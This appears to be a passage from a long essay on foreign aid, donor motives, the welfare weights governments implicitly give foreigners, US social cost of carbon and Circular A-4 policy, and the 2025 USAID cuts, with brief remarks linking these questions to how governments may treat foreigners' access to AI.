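Aid recovered after 2000. That year the UN's members adopted the Millennium Declaration, which led to a set of goals for 2015 on poverty, schooling and disease. Donors set firm targets at a conference in Monterrey in 2002 and promised more at the Gleneagles summit in 2005. The US government began its HIV programme, PEPFAR, in 2003. Ahmad and colleagues call 2001 to 2010 the most generous decade in the history of aid. The attacks of September 2001 also contributed to the increase, since Iraq and Afghanistan became two of the largest recipients. Debt relief for Iraq and Nigeria inflated the totals for 2005 and 2006.

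### Britain's law, and the rise of 2019 to 2023

Britain went furthest in trying to bind itself. The official notes to the *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* trace its 0.7% target to the UN resolution. The Act required a minister to ensure that Britain met the target every year. But a minister who missed it only had to explain why to Parliament, and could cite economic or fiscal circumstances, and the Act gave no one the right to go to court over the failure.

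From 2013 to 2020 the British government met its target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. In November 2020, with the pandemic driving up borrowing, it announced that aid would fall to 0.5% the following year, saving about £4 billion. In a YouGov poll that month, about two-thirds of Britons supported a cut. In July 2021 the House of Commons voted by 333 to 298 for a plan to restore 0.7% only when the government was no longer borrowing for day-to-day spending and debt was falling. The legal promise to foreigners had lasted six years, and the government set it aside without repealing the 2015 Act that contained it.

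Other donors were increasing aid at the time. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the real rise between 2019 and 2023 at 32.7%. More than half of the rise came in 2022, when aid grew by 16.8%. Growth had been 4.0% in 2020 and 8.1% the year after, and it dropped to 1.0% in 2023. The 2020 increase came while donors' economies shrank by about 4%, which shows that recessions do not always lead donors to cut aid.

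Much of the jump in 2022 was due to the war in Ukraine. Donors may count the cost of housing refugees in their own countries as aid for the first twelve months, and this made up about 14% of all aid that year. Direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa fell by almost 8% in the same year, according to the OECD's first estimate. Ukraine and refugees explain only part of the rise, since spending on ordinary development programmes also grew by 24.2% between 2019 and 2024. Still, ONE Data calculates that only 12.9% of aid in 2024 went to low-income countries. Total aid fell by 6.1% that year, before the much larger cuts of 2025.

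### What donors get in return

Governments usually offer moral and selfish reasons for aid together. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Report from the Chairman of the OECD Development Assistance Committee for 1970* (1971) mentioned moral responsibility, human solidarity and justice, then added that helping poor countries served rich countries' own political and economic interests. Official statements are therefore of little use for telling the motives apart, so researchers have looked instead at who gets the money and when.

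Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international relations, set out the case for self-interest in 1962, though without a dataset. His essay, *A Political Theory of Foreign Aid*, divided aid into six kinds: humanitarian, subsistence, military, prestige, bribery, and aid for economic development. He argued that only humanitarian aid was non-political in itself, and that even it could serve a political purpose. He thought much of what governments called development aid was really a bribe, paid to another government for political services. He did not object to bribes as such, but thought a government that mistook a bribe for an investment in growth would be disappointed with the results.

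In *Who Gives Foreign Aid to Whom and Why?* (2000), Alberto Alesina and David Dollar estimated how aid varied with recipients' poverty, population, openness to trade, democracy, colonial past and voting record at the UN. They used five-year averages of aid from each donor to each recipient between 1970 and 1994. Countries one standard deviation above the average for democracy received about 40% more aid. The equivalent increase was nearly 90% for years spent as a colony and about 170% for voting with Japan at the UN. Britain gave 78% of its aid to its former colonies, and France 57%.

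These are correlations. Governments that vote together may simply agree, and a former colonial power may know its old colonies better or feel guilty about them. The study also found that most donors gave more aid to poorer countries, and that countries got more aid after they became democratic. But a badly run former colony could still get more than an equally poor country with good policies and no colonial past.

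Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker published a cleaner test of donors' motives in 2006. Ten of the UN Security Council's fifteen members serve two-year terms and then have to leave. A country's poverty hardly changes when it joins, but its vote suddenly becomes valuable. Using data for 1946 to 2001, they compared each country's aid while it was on the council with its aid in other years. American aid rose by 59% and aid from UN agencies by 8%. For a typical developing country, this meant an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in years when the council was often in the news. The increase began around the time of election and disappeared soon after the term ended. It is hard to think of a humanitarian reason for that pattern, though it involves only extra aid to a few countries at a time, not the whole aid budget.

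American food aid has depended on the size of American harvests as well as on hunger abroad. Under farm-support laws the government bought surplus wheat, so it had more to give away after a large harvest. *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (2014), by Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian, used this link to test whether food aid causes wars, with data on 125 developing countries between 1971 and 2006. Because wars also attract food aid, Nunn and Qian looked only at the changes in aid that came from the previous year's American harvest, which recipients' wars could not have influenced. They gave these changes more weight in countries that received food aid regularly. An extra 1,000 tonnes of wheat aid raised the chance of civil conflict by about 0.3 percentage points, perhaps because armed groups stole the food.

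Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett dispute that result. They argue that slow trends alone could produce the correlation, because American wheat production and conflict in the regular recipients both rose and later fell over the period. Their objection matters much less to the point about motives. Congress required the programme to buy American food and ship much of it on American vessels. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found in 2007 that transport and other business costs accounted for about 65% of spending on emergency food aid. Sending cash to buy food near the hungry would often have fed more people, but farmers and shipping companies could influence Congress through votes and lobbying.

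Donors have used other aid to win contracts. In the early 1990s they negotiated limits on "tied" aid, which the recipient must spend on goods from the donor country. Führer says the United States was especially worried that rivals were using cheap loans to win business in telecommunications, transport and power. The United States also wanted to record the cancellation of Egypt's military debts as development aid, at $1 billion to $2 billion a year. As this episode shows, some of the giving counted in the table above had little to do with poor people.

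### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory tries to explain why elected leaders in particular would buy favours with aid. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later applied it to aid. The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, while in a dictatorship it may be a few hundred officers and relatives.

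A leader can reward this coalition with private goods, such as money and jobs, or with public goods, such as safety and clean air, which benefit everyone. Suppose the leader has a budget *M*, spends *g* on public goods worth *u*(*g*) to each person, and divides the rest equally among *n* supporters. Each supporter then gets

*u*(*g*) + (*M* − *g*)/*n*.

A leader with *n* supporters does best by spending on public goods until one more dollar adds only 1/*n* of a dollar to each supporter's welfare. The last dollar must be worth at least a cent to each supporter if there are 100 of them, but only a hundred-thousandth of a cent if there are 10 million. Leaders with large coalitions therefore provide more public goods, regardless of their character.

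The argument about aid builds on this:

1. A policy concession from a foreign government can be a public good for the donor's citizens. It might be an airbase, a vote at the UN, or help against terrorists.
2. Suppose a concession is worth *v* to each of the donor leader's *n* supporters. Paying for it with aid *A* takes *A*/*n* from each of them, so the leader gains if *nv* > *A*.
3. The recipient's people dislike the concession, or their government would have made it for nothing. Suppose it costs each of them *h*.
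4. The recipient's leader has to compensate only the *m* supporters he needs, so he accepts if *A* > *mh*.
5. A deal is therefore possible when *mh* < *nv*, which is most likely when the donor's leader needs many supporters and the recipient's leader needs few.

For example, suppose a concession by the recipient country is worth $2 to each of the donor leader's 50 million supporters and costs each person in the recipient country $50. The donor's leader will pay up to $100 million for it. A dictator with 2,000 supporters can compensate them for $100,000, so a deal is easy to reach. An elected leader who needs 5 million supporters would want $250 million, which is more than the donor will pay. In the dictatorship, everyone outside the dictator's circle bears the cost and gets nothing. This account gives no weight to foreigners' welfare, yet it still produces foreign aid, some of which makes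 most people in the recipient country worse off.

The theory predicts that democracies will give more aid than autocracies, and that they will get aid less often than dictatorships but be paid more when they do. Autocrats will give mainly when a concession in return helps them and their small circle stay in power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that OECD countries' aid between 1960 and 2001 fits these predictions. In a 2010 study they also found that temporary members of the Security Council grew about 3.5% less over four years than comparable countries, with worse results in autocracies. Slower growth is what one would expect if the extra aid that Kuziemko and Werker measured was payment for votes, though other explanations are possible.

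The critics' main complaint is about measurement. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reanalysed the tests in the original book, which were mostly about domestic policy. The book had compared the effects of coalition size and democracy after removing from its measure of democracy whatever overlapped with coalition size, so any effect the two shared was attributed to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone used the ordinary measure of democracy, many of the results disappeared. The theory's proponents replied with new tests in the same journal. Other scholars doubt whether anyone can measure a dictator's winning coalition from outside. The usual index has only five levels and relies on formal features, such as whether a country has an elected legislature.

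Some autocracies have also given far more aid than one would expect. Saudi Arabia gave well over 1% of its national income in the early 1980s, a larger share than almost any democracy. The OECD's *Development Co-operation Report 2011* puts its aid at $5.1 billion in 2008 and $3.2 billion in 2009, while China gave about $1.9 billion in 2009 from an economy more than ten times as large. Much of the Saudi money went to Arab neighbours, and the report says that aid from the Gulf states helped to stabilize the region. The theory could explain this aid as the royal family buying its own safety, but if it can explain both stingy and generous autocrats, it is little help in predicting how a given autocrat will treat foreigners.

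### Aid that is hard to explain as a purchase

David Lumsdaine made the fullest case for moral motives in *Moral Vision in International Politics* (1993). He studied eighteen donor countries from 1949 to 1989, relying more on many comparisons than on any one estimate. He reasoned that if donors gave mainly for their own benefit, the countries giving the largest shares of their national income should be those with colonies, military ambitions or big export interests in the Third World. Increasingly, they were small countries with few such interests. Aid's strongest supporters at home were churches, left-wing parties and people who gave to charity, while the companies that stood to profit were less prominent. Donors also moved money toward poorer countries over time and put fewer conditions on where it was spent. Alain Noël and Jean-Philippe Thérien found in 1995 that countries whose welfare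 states treated citizens more equally also gave more abroad.

Lumsdaine's choice of a period that ends in 1989 helps his case. A moral commitment should have survived the end of the Cold War, so the 40% fall in aid per person in Africa suggests that morality was a smaller part of several large donors' motives than he thought. His argument works better for the Nordic countries. Scott Gates and Anke Hoeffler found in 2004 that Nordic aid went more to poor countries and to those that respected human rights, and that it did not follow UN votes or trade as other donors' aid did. Sweden, Norway and Denmark could have hoped for prestige in return, but helping the poor brings prestige only if other people think the poor matter.

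Even in the Nordic countries, where voters care about foreigners, foreigners are among the first to lose when there is less money or when somebody closer needs help. Finland gave 0.8% of its national income in aid in 1991, just as it entered a severe depression. By 1994 its share was down to about 0.31%, and it has never returned to 0.7%. In 2015, when many refugees arrived, Sweden counted the cost of hosting them at home as aid, and this made up about a third of its total.

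PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, is hard to explain by national advantage alone. When President George W. Bush proposed it in January 2003, only about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving HIV drugs. He asked for $15 billion over five years, and Congress agreed that May with votes from both parties. Evangelical Christians, AIDS activists and Bush's own advisers had all pressed for it. Most of the money went to fifteen countries, mostly in Africa, including Botswana, Zambia and Mozambique, which had many infections but little strategic value to the United States.

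In 2012, Eran Bendavid and colleagues estimated PEPFAR's effect using survey data on more than 1.5 million adults in 27 African countries. They compared changes in death rates in nine of the programme's main countries with those in eighteen others. Adults in the nine countries had about 16% lower odds of dying between 2004 and 2008 than the trend elsewhere would imply (95% confidence interval 1% to 28%). They calculated that this meant about 740,000 fewer deaths. The interval is wide, and the countries differed in other ways, although the comparison countries also received some help with HIV from other donors, which would make PEPFAR's effect look smaller. By 2024 the programme was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people. The US government's figure of about 25 million lives saved is less certain than the number of people on treatment because it comes from models of what would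 have happened without the programme.

American interests also shaped PEPFAR. Officials feared that AIDS would destroy African armies and governments, and the programme earned the United States considerable goodwill. At first it bought mostly brand-name drugs, and Congress required it to spend a third of its prevention money on promoting abstinence until marriage. But gaining influence did not require keeping millions of people alive for decades, many of them poor villagers whose opinion of America hardly mattered to Washington.

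The fall in drug prices also helped. Bush told Congress that the cost of a year's drugs for one patient had fallen from $12,000 to under $300. In the earlier inequality, *C* had become about forty times smaller while *B* stayed the same, so a welfare weight that had been too low to justify treating Africans was now high enough. The whole programme cost about $3 billion a year, or less than three cents for every $100 of American income, so even weak concern for foreigners was enough to save a great many of them.

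### Voters who choose differently

Aid has continued for more than seventy years, through recessions and changes of government, usually at about a third of one percent of donors' income. An aid budget of that size can come from voters who care a little about foreigners, leaders who want favours from other governments, or both. The evidence that donors want favours is strong enough that poor people should expect more help when their government has something to offer. But PEPFAR and most Nordic aid make little sense unless donors also care about foreigners, so favours can't be the only motive.

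Democracy and wealth do not determine how much aid a country gives to foreigners. In 2024, according to the OECD (2025), Norway gave 1.02% of its national income, Luxembourg 1.00%, Sweden 0.79% and Denmark 0.71%. The United States, with an income per person similar to Denmark's, gave 0.22%. All these governments answer to voters and their leaders need large coalitions, so selectorate theory does little to explain why the other four gave three to five times as large a share as the United States. The difference probably depends on what citizens expect of their state, which parties they elect, and how much a small country could gain by spending the money on influence instead.

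This variation is both encouraging and worrying for people who will depend on other countries' AI. A government that answers to its own citizens can be fairly generous to foreigners. But the four countries that met the target in 2024 are small, and none has a frontier AI laboratory. The United States has several. It was the largest donor in 56 of the 66 years to 2025 because its economy is so big, but it gave a smaller share of its income than most other donors.

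## Estimates and official rules for how much a foreigner counts, 2002 to 2025

The US government may give little aid because it cares little about foreigners, or because it expects aid to achieve little. The singer Bono and Paul O'Neill, then the US treasury secretary, argued over these explanations while touring Africa together in May 2002, with Bono blaming rich countries and O'Neill blaming waste and corruption. That September, *Why World Redistribution Fails* (Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki, 2002) took up the dispute and calculated what American aid implied about the value of a foreigner's welfare. The paper also tested an explanation from the economics of taxation, that taxing people to pay for transfers discourages work, so even a government that cared equally about everyone might not send much abroad.

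### The weight that American aid implies

In their model, each government taxes everyone's earnings at the same rate and pays everyone the same cash grant. A higher rate pays for a larger grant, which helps the poor most, but it also leads people to work less. Each government picks the rate that maximises its citizens' welfare, with extra weight on the badly off.

Kopczuk and colleagues solved this problem for 118 countries with about 93% of the world's people. For each country, they chose a spread of earning abilities that reproduced its measured inequality and average income. They assumed that all governments dislike inequality to the same degree. They calculated a best tax rate of 13% for the Slovak Republic, where incomes were unusually equal, and 82% for Gabon, where they were very unequal.

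All this redistribution within countries barely reduced world inequality. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone consumes the same amount and 1 if one person consumes everything. For world consumption, it was 0.695 with no taxes anywhere and 0.689 when every country had its best tax. Most of the world's inequality is between countries, and no government has both the world's richest and poorest people among its citizens.

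Next they replaced the 118 national taxes with one world tax. The imaginary planner who sets it is border-neutral, meaning she gives everyone's welfare the same weight wherever they live. Her best tax takes 62% of everyone's earnings and pays everyone $3,112 a year, which was more than the average income in 73 countries. The Gini coefficient falls to 0.25. The average American sends $16,432 a year abroad, and the average Indian receives $2,666.

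The world tax also cuts hours worked by more than half, mainly because of a sharp drop in poor countries, and leaves the 25 richest countries worse off. The planner allowed for these effects when she chose the rate, and she would still have sent about 500 times the $33 per American that the United States actually gave in aid in 1998. The harm done by taxation therefore cannot explain why actual aid was so small.

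That left Bono's explanation and O'Neill's. Let *λ* be the welfare that a country's people gain from one more dollar of public money. It is far higher in Ethiopia than in the United States. If the US government gives Ethiopians a welfare weight *w*, and expects a share *a* of its aid to go to waste, it should stop giving when

*λ*(United States) = *w* × (1 − *a*) × *λ*(Ethiopia).

Both values of *λ* come from the model, and the calculation also adjusts for differences in the cost of living. The result is *w*(1 − *a*), the weight multiplied by the share of aid that is not wasted. The calculation cannot separate the weight from that share, so it cannot show whether Bono or O'Neill was right.

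| Dislike of inequality in the model | Average foreigner | Poland | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Medium (main case) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.0035 |
| Strong | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

In the main case, the average foreigner counts for 16% of an American. An Ethiopian, from the poorest country in the study, counts for 1/2000 of an American. The figures for poor countries depend heavily on how much the government is assumed to dislike inequality. A government that dislikes inequality more should see more good in sending a dollar to India, so if it keeps the dollar, it must care less about Indians. Kopczuk and colleagues published a version of the paper in the *European Economic Review* in 2005.

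If the US government counted Ethiopians the same as Americans, it would have to believe that only 1/2000th of its aid arrives. (In the working paper's introduction, 1/2000th of the transfer is "wasted", apparently a slip for all but 1/2000th.) Even if 5% arrives, the government gives an Ethiopian only 1/100 of the weight it gives an American. O'Neill was right that some aid is wasted, but a programme like PEPFAR, which kept millions of people alive, could not have worked if 99.95% of its money had disappeared. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from a low weight, or from something the model leaves out.

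The 16% average is less informative than the figures for the poorest countries because it includes many weights that are only upper limits. The weights in the table come from the version of the model with no transfers between countries, which is close enough to reality when actual aid is $33 a head. But when a government sends a country no aid, the model gives only the highest weight consistent with that choice. The study's figure for France is 0.82, for example, but the French are nearly as rich as Americans, so the United States would send France nothing whether it counted a French person at 0.82 or at zero.

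### A simpler version, and why it hardly moves

A much cruder calculation gives similar answers. Suppose that an extra dollar is worth less to a person the more she already consumes, and that a number *e* sets how quickly its value falls. At *e* = 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. At *e* = 2, it is worth four times as much. A government that wants nothing in return should give until the dollar its citizen loses matters as much to it as the part of that dollar which arrives, so

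*w* × (1 − waste) = (recipient's consumption / donor's consumption)^*e*.

The numbers below are illustrative and assume that the recipient consumes $700 a year and the donor's citizen $45,000. The last column assumes that aid supplied 5% of the recipient's $700, or $35, and that the donors then halved that aid.

| Value of *e* | Implied weight × share not wasted | After donors halve their aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
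| 1 | 1/64 | 1/66 |
| 1.5 | about 1/515 | about 1/535 |
| 2 | about 1/4,130 | about 1/4,350 |

Halving the aid lowers the implied weight by only 2.5% to 5%. The weight depends on how poor the recipient is compared with the donor, and aid is too small to change that gap much, so the formula cannot be used to distinguish generous donors from ungenerous ones. Norway gives more than four times as large a share of its income as the United States does, but the two governments' implied weights are nearly the same because their citizens are about equally rich and the people they help are equally poor.

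The effect on people who lose the aid may be much larger than 5%, because donors don't spread their money evenly over everything that poor people consume. Much of it pays for a few things, such as HIV drugs, without which people die. A cut like the one in 2025 can therefore cause many deaths while barely changing the weight given to foreigners, which was already close to zero.

Prices for saving lives give another rough check, which does not depend on *e*. In the mid-2000s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued preventing one American death at about $7.4 million. PEPFAR's budget and Bendavid's estimate of its effect imply that the programme was then preventing deaths at roughly $20,000 each. If the government turned down more programmes at that price, it was giving a foreigner's life less than about 1/370 of the weight of an American's. The next programme might have cost more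 per life, and the American figure reflects what Americans would pay for their own safety, so the true upper limit could easily be several times higher, though still very low.

### Other reasons for a small aid budget

Donors can free-ride on each other. If Americans and Germans both want Ethiopians to live better, each government has a reason to leave the giving to the other, and both may give less than they would if they decided together. A joint decision would reflect the concern of people in all the donor countries. Americans are roughly a third of those people, so if they all care equally, free riding makes the American weight look about three times too low. Correcting for this raises the estimate from 1/2000 to about 1/700. However, free riding should tempt small countries most, because their aid makes little difference to the total, yet the most generous donors are small countries.

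Another objection is that the formula assumes donors are trying to help the poorest, when much aid has other purposes. Accounting for those purposes would lower the implied weight on foreigners. If part of the American budget bought airbases and votes, only the rest reflects concern for foreigners. Kopczuk and colleagues also point out that their model spreads aid over a recipient country's whole population. If donors can target the poorest people there and still give so little, the implied weight is even lower.

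Foreigners also gain from rich countries through migration and trade, which aid budgets don't include. In recent years migrants have sent roughly three times as much money to poorer countries as governments have given in aid, and exports have probably lifted more people out of poverty than either remittances or aid. But rich countries gain too, from migrants' work and cheaper imports. These are cases with a large return *R* in the earlier inequality, yet governments often restrict them. Aid figures alone understate how much good rich countries do for foreigners, but I doubt they understate by much how far those countries' governments care about them.

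A government might also count a foreigner's welfare fully but believe that it holds tax money in trust for the people who paid it. Calculations from aid budgets cannot rule this out. But that belief is a better reason for not paying for a foreigner's medicine than for polluting her river, and pollution is the area in which the US government has had to state in writing how much weight it gives to foreigners.

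### The price of a tonne of carbon

US federal agencies compare the benefits and costs of major regulations. For climate rules, they have used the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from releasing one more tonne of carbon dioxide, including lost crops and damaged property. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so most of the damage from a tonne released in Ohio falls outside the United States. An agency that counts only domestic damage gives a dollar lost in Malawi a weight of zero, while one that counts global damage gives it the same weight as a dollar lost in Ohio.

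The EPA began using the measure after a 2008 court ruling on vehicle fuel efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The values below come from the same report.

| Year | Whose damage agencies counted | Dollars per tonne | Discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Everyone's | 50 (2007 dollars) | 2.5% |
| 2019 | United States only | 1 to 8 (2016 dollars) | 7% to 3% |
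| 2021 | Everyone's | 89 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% |
| 2023 | Everyone's | 140 to 380 (2020 dollars) | 2.5% to 1.5% |

The values for 2010, 2021 and 2023 are for a tonne released in 2030. The 2019 values come from a rule on power plants. By then, EPA had limited the measure to domestic damage, and President Trump had disbanded the interagency group behind the earlier estimates, in 2017.

Leaving out foreigners explains only part of the drop from $50 to single figures, because the discount rate changed too. This rate reduces the value of damage for every year it lies in the future. At 7%, $100 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $3 today, and at 2% it counts as about $37. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office compared the global and domestic estimates at the same 3% rate and in the same year's dollars, and found that the global one was about seven times as large. Raising the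 rate from 3% to 7% cut the domestic estimate by a factor of about eight. So leaving out foreigners and raising the discount rate had effects of similar size.

A factor of seven is enough to change a decision. A rule that costs companies $30 for each tonne they avoid releasing passes a cost-benefit test if a tonne does $50 of damage, but fails if it does $7. The lower estimates helped the first Trump administration repeal or weaken several existing rules.

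The Biden administration went back to counting global damage in 2021. The earlier figures already counted everyone, so EPA's much higher figures of 2023 came from newer science and lower discount rates. Trump withdrew the estimates again on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Jeffrey Clark, acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, then told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) that the government no longer had a uniform value for the harm from greenhouse gases. According to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, the value this guidance ended was $190 a tonne.

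Clark's main reason was uncertainty. He listed eight things he thought nobody could estimate well enough, including future economic growth in every country and whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Where a statute requires agencies to consider emissions, he told them to do the minimum and look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more, to "prioritize the interests of the American people". The reporter Lisa Friedman quoted Michael Greenstone, an economist who had championed the measure, as saying that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

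The 2025 change went further than the one in 2017. The domestic-only estimate left out harm to foreigners but still valued harm to Americans at a few dollars a tonne. Without any estimate, an agency leaves out harm to Americans too. The change looks more like a decision to stop regulating emissions than a decision to give foreigners less weight, since their weight was already zero.

### Circular A-4

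Circular A-4 was behind these changes. It is a more general guide to cost-benefit analysis, which the White House Office of Management and Budget writes for federal agencies. The 2003 edition told agencies to focus on benefits and costs to "citizens and residents" of the United States, and to report any effects beyond its borders separately. An Indian engineer in California counts in full as a resident, although he cannot vote, while a nurse in Malawi does not count in the main analysis.

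The budget office replaced the 2003 edition in November 2023, in a notice titled *Issuance of Revised OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023). The new edition still put citizens and residents first, as the National Law Review noted, but it let agencies include noncitizens abroad in the main analysis in some cases. Agencies that did so normally had to show the effects on Americans separately if they could do so with reasonable accuracy, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*.

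The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023), a long reply to public comments, sets out when counting people abroad would be especially appropriate:

- when effects on them are a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that are hard to measure directly;
- when effects on them stand in for wider national interests, such as security and diplomacy;
- when counting them may persuade other countries to control a shared problem too;
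- when domestic or international law requires or supports it.

The first three reasons concern benefits to Americans, and the fourth concerns existing US obligations. None of the four is that people abroad suffer the harm. In the earlier inequality, the 2023 edition told agencies to look harder for the return *R* but did not change *w*. The officials who wrote it may have cared about foreigners and chosen arguments that a court or a hostile Congress would accept. Either way, the most generous edition of the American guide justified counting foreigners almost entirely by the benefits to Americans.

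The revised edition lasted a little over a year. In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to follow the 2003 edition when they estimated the harm from greenhouse gases, and a second order that month told the budget office to reinstate it for all regulations. If an agency used an AI system to draft its cost-benefit analyses, it would presumably give the system whichever edition was in force, so whether the system counted the nurse in Malawi would depend on who was president.

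### Should a regulator count people who cannot vote?

The legal argument for counting only Americans is that an agency has no powers beyond those Congress gave it. Congress usually passes laws to protect people in the United States, so an official who makes American companies pay for benefits in Bangladesh may be exceeding her authority. Several groups made this argument to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in 2023, and some also raised constitutional objections. One business federation argued that agencies could consider foreigners only in areas such as diplomacy, defence and trade, where other governments might retaliate against Americans. OMB replied that limits on what an agency may consider when setting a standard do not necessarily limit what its analysis may disclose. It also saw no good evidence that retaliation happened only in the areas the federation described.

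US courts have not settled whether agencies should count climate damage abroad. In 2016 a federal appeals court let the Energy Department count global damage in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a judge in California rejected a domestic-only estimate for methane. In 2022 a judge in Louisiana blocked the Biden administration's global estimates, but an appeals court let agencies use them again.

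The ethical case for counting only domestic effects begins with who pays. Critics of the 2023 edition said that foreigners would benefit from American rules and bear almost none of the costs. A government that asks its citizens for sacrifices owes them an account of what they get in return, and foreigners have their own governments to look after them. I think this argument describes aid fairly but fits pollution badly. When the United States relaxes an emissions rule, Americans get the savings and people abroad get much of the damage. Most moral traditions hold that the duty not to harm strangers is stronger than the duty to help them, so a government could reasonably refuse to fund a clinic in Bangladesh and still owe Bangladeshis some account of the floods it makes worse.

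Another argument for counting benefits to foreigners is consistency. Agencies have long included some costs to foreigners when they add up the costs of a rule, because foreigners own shares in American companies and some of the production that American rules affect takes place abroad. An agency that counts those costs but ignores the benefits to foreigners will judge too many rules not worth having. The budget office gave this inconsistency as one of its reasons for revising the guide.

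Even the global estimates of climate damage did not count everyone's welfare equally, because they added up damage in dollars. A flood that destroys everything a farmer in Malawi owns may cost fewer dollars than one that ruins an American's car. By the simple formula above, treating those dollars as equal gives a person living on $700 a year a welfare weight between 1/64 and 1/4,130, the same range that the aid calculation gave.

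American agencies have usually treated poor Americans' dollars in the same way, so the global estimates did not single out foreigners. The 2023 edition also gave agencies an optional method for putting more weight on poor people's losses, according to the National Law Review. The German Environment Agency went further in 2020 and recommended a figure of €195 a tonne, which gives extra weight to losses in poorer countries, although a low discount rate also raises it.

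### What reciprocity can justify

The strongest self-interested argument for counting foreigners is reciprocity. If every country cuts emissions only as far as its own citizens benefit, each ignores most of the damage it does, and all end up with a hotter climate than they would have chosen together. If a country counts the damage it does abroad, and others respond by counting the damage they do to it, its citizens may be better off.

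We can work out roughly how much response this takes. If the global estimate is seven times the domestic one, the United States suffers about a seventh of the damage from each tonne. Call the global damage *D*, and suppose that for each tonne the United States cuts, other countries cut *k* more tonnes than they would have done. Americans then gain

(1 + *k*) × *D*/7.

If other countries make no cuts in response to an American cut, *k* is zero and American self-interest justifies only the domestic figure. If they cut one tonne for each American tonne, it justifies two-sevenths of the global figure. It justifies the full global figure only when *k* reaches 6. The United States releases about 13% of the world's carbon dioxide, so other countries release nearly seven tonnes for each American tonne. A response of six tonnes therefore means that almost every other country matches the American cut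 in proportion. Reciprocity is still a good reason to use more than the domestic figure.

Opponents doubted that other countries would respond at all. An oil industry group and its allies called it "extremely speculative" to tie American rules to foreign responses, and other business groups expected foreign governments to take the benefit and do nothing. Arthur Fraas and colleagues suggested giving credit only for cuts under binding agreements, not for pledges. The Office of Management and Budget replied that agencies should look at the evidence in each case, and treat the likely actions of foreign governments as they would those of American states. This is sensible, but it gave agencies much room to assume the response they wanted. Canada based its own social cost of carbon on the American global estimates, which shows that governments sometimes copy each other's methods, though copying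 an estimate is much easier than closing a coal plant.

Malawi emits so little carbon dioxide that it has almost nothing to offer in such an exchange. It still benefits, because the countries that make the exchange cannot exclude others from a cooler climate. But a government that controls an AI model can grant access to countries that offer something in return and refuse it to Malawi.

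## The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026

Foreign donors pay for about 60% of Malawi's health spending. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), donor governments' health aid to the country will probably fall by half between 2024 and 2026. Much of the loss results from decisions that a few officials in Washington made in the first weeks of 2025.

### Closing USAID

President Trump paused foreign development aid for 90 days on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so that officials could check whether each programme served American interests. Four days later the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed more than $35 billion in 2024, told charities and contractors to stop work they had already begun. *Overview of President Trump’s Executive Actions on Global Health* (2025), a running record by the health policy research group KFF, lists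 military financing for Israel and Egypt and emergency food aid as the first exceptions. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, exempted life-saving humanitarian aid on 28 January, and HIV treatment got a limited exemption on 1 February.

Many exempt programmes still stayed fully or partly shut. The administration was sending home the Washington staff who ran them, and organizations with exemptions struggled to get paid or to get permission to restart, according to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*. Disorder therefore caused some of the early harm, by disrupting services that the government had said it wanted to keep.

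On 10 March Rubio announced that he had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts, after a six-week review. The administration never published formal results of the review. On 1 July it closed the agency and moved what was left to the State Department. Under a 1998 law only Congress can abolish USAID, so the agency still legally exists. In April 2026 officials told Congress that they would use remaining money, including $2 billion meant for health programmes, to pay for shutting the agency down.

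In his order on aid, Trump complained that the "foreign aid industry and bureaucracy" did not serve American interests and often worked against American values. In another order the same day, he told the State Department to "always put America and American citizens first". Few governments have written so plainly that they rank citizens above foreigners, although a government that puts citizens first can still give foreigners anything from nearly full weight to none.

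### Congress, the courts and money that expired

Several American organizations and unions for USAID's employees sued. In February 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to lift the freeze on existing awards, and the Supreme Court refused to overturn his order. In March the judge ordered officials to pay for all work finished by 13 February and to make available the full amount that Congress had voted for aid. An appeals court reversed part of the March order in August. It held that the organizations could not sue under the law on withheld funds, because only the comptroller general, who heads the US Government Accountability Office, could do that.

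Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid in July 2025 at Trump's request, though senators first removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR, the HIV programme. At the end of August Trump tried to cancel another $4.9 billion without a vote, using a tactic known as a pocket rescission. A president may withhold money briefly while Congress considers a request to cancel it. Trump sent his request so late that the money would expire on 30 September, before Congress had to act.

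The judge ordered officials to spend the money before it expired, but on 26 September the Supreme Court let them withhold the $4 billion still in dispute. The Court thought the organizations probably had no right to sue, and it never decided whether pocket rescissions are legal (Executive Watch, *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, 2026). The Government Accountability Office considers them unlawful. Trump used another in September 2026 to cancel $810 million, most of it meant for refugees in the United States (Steptoe, *The Topline*, 2026).

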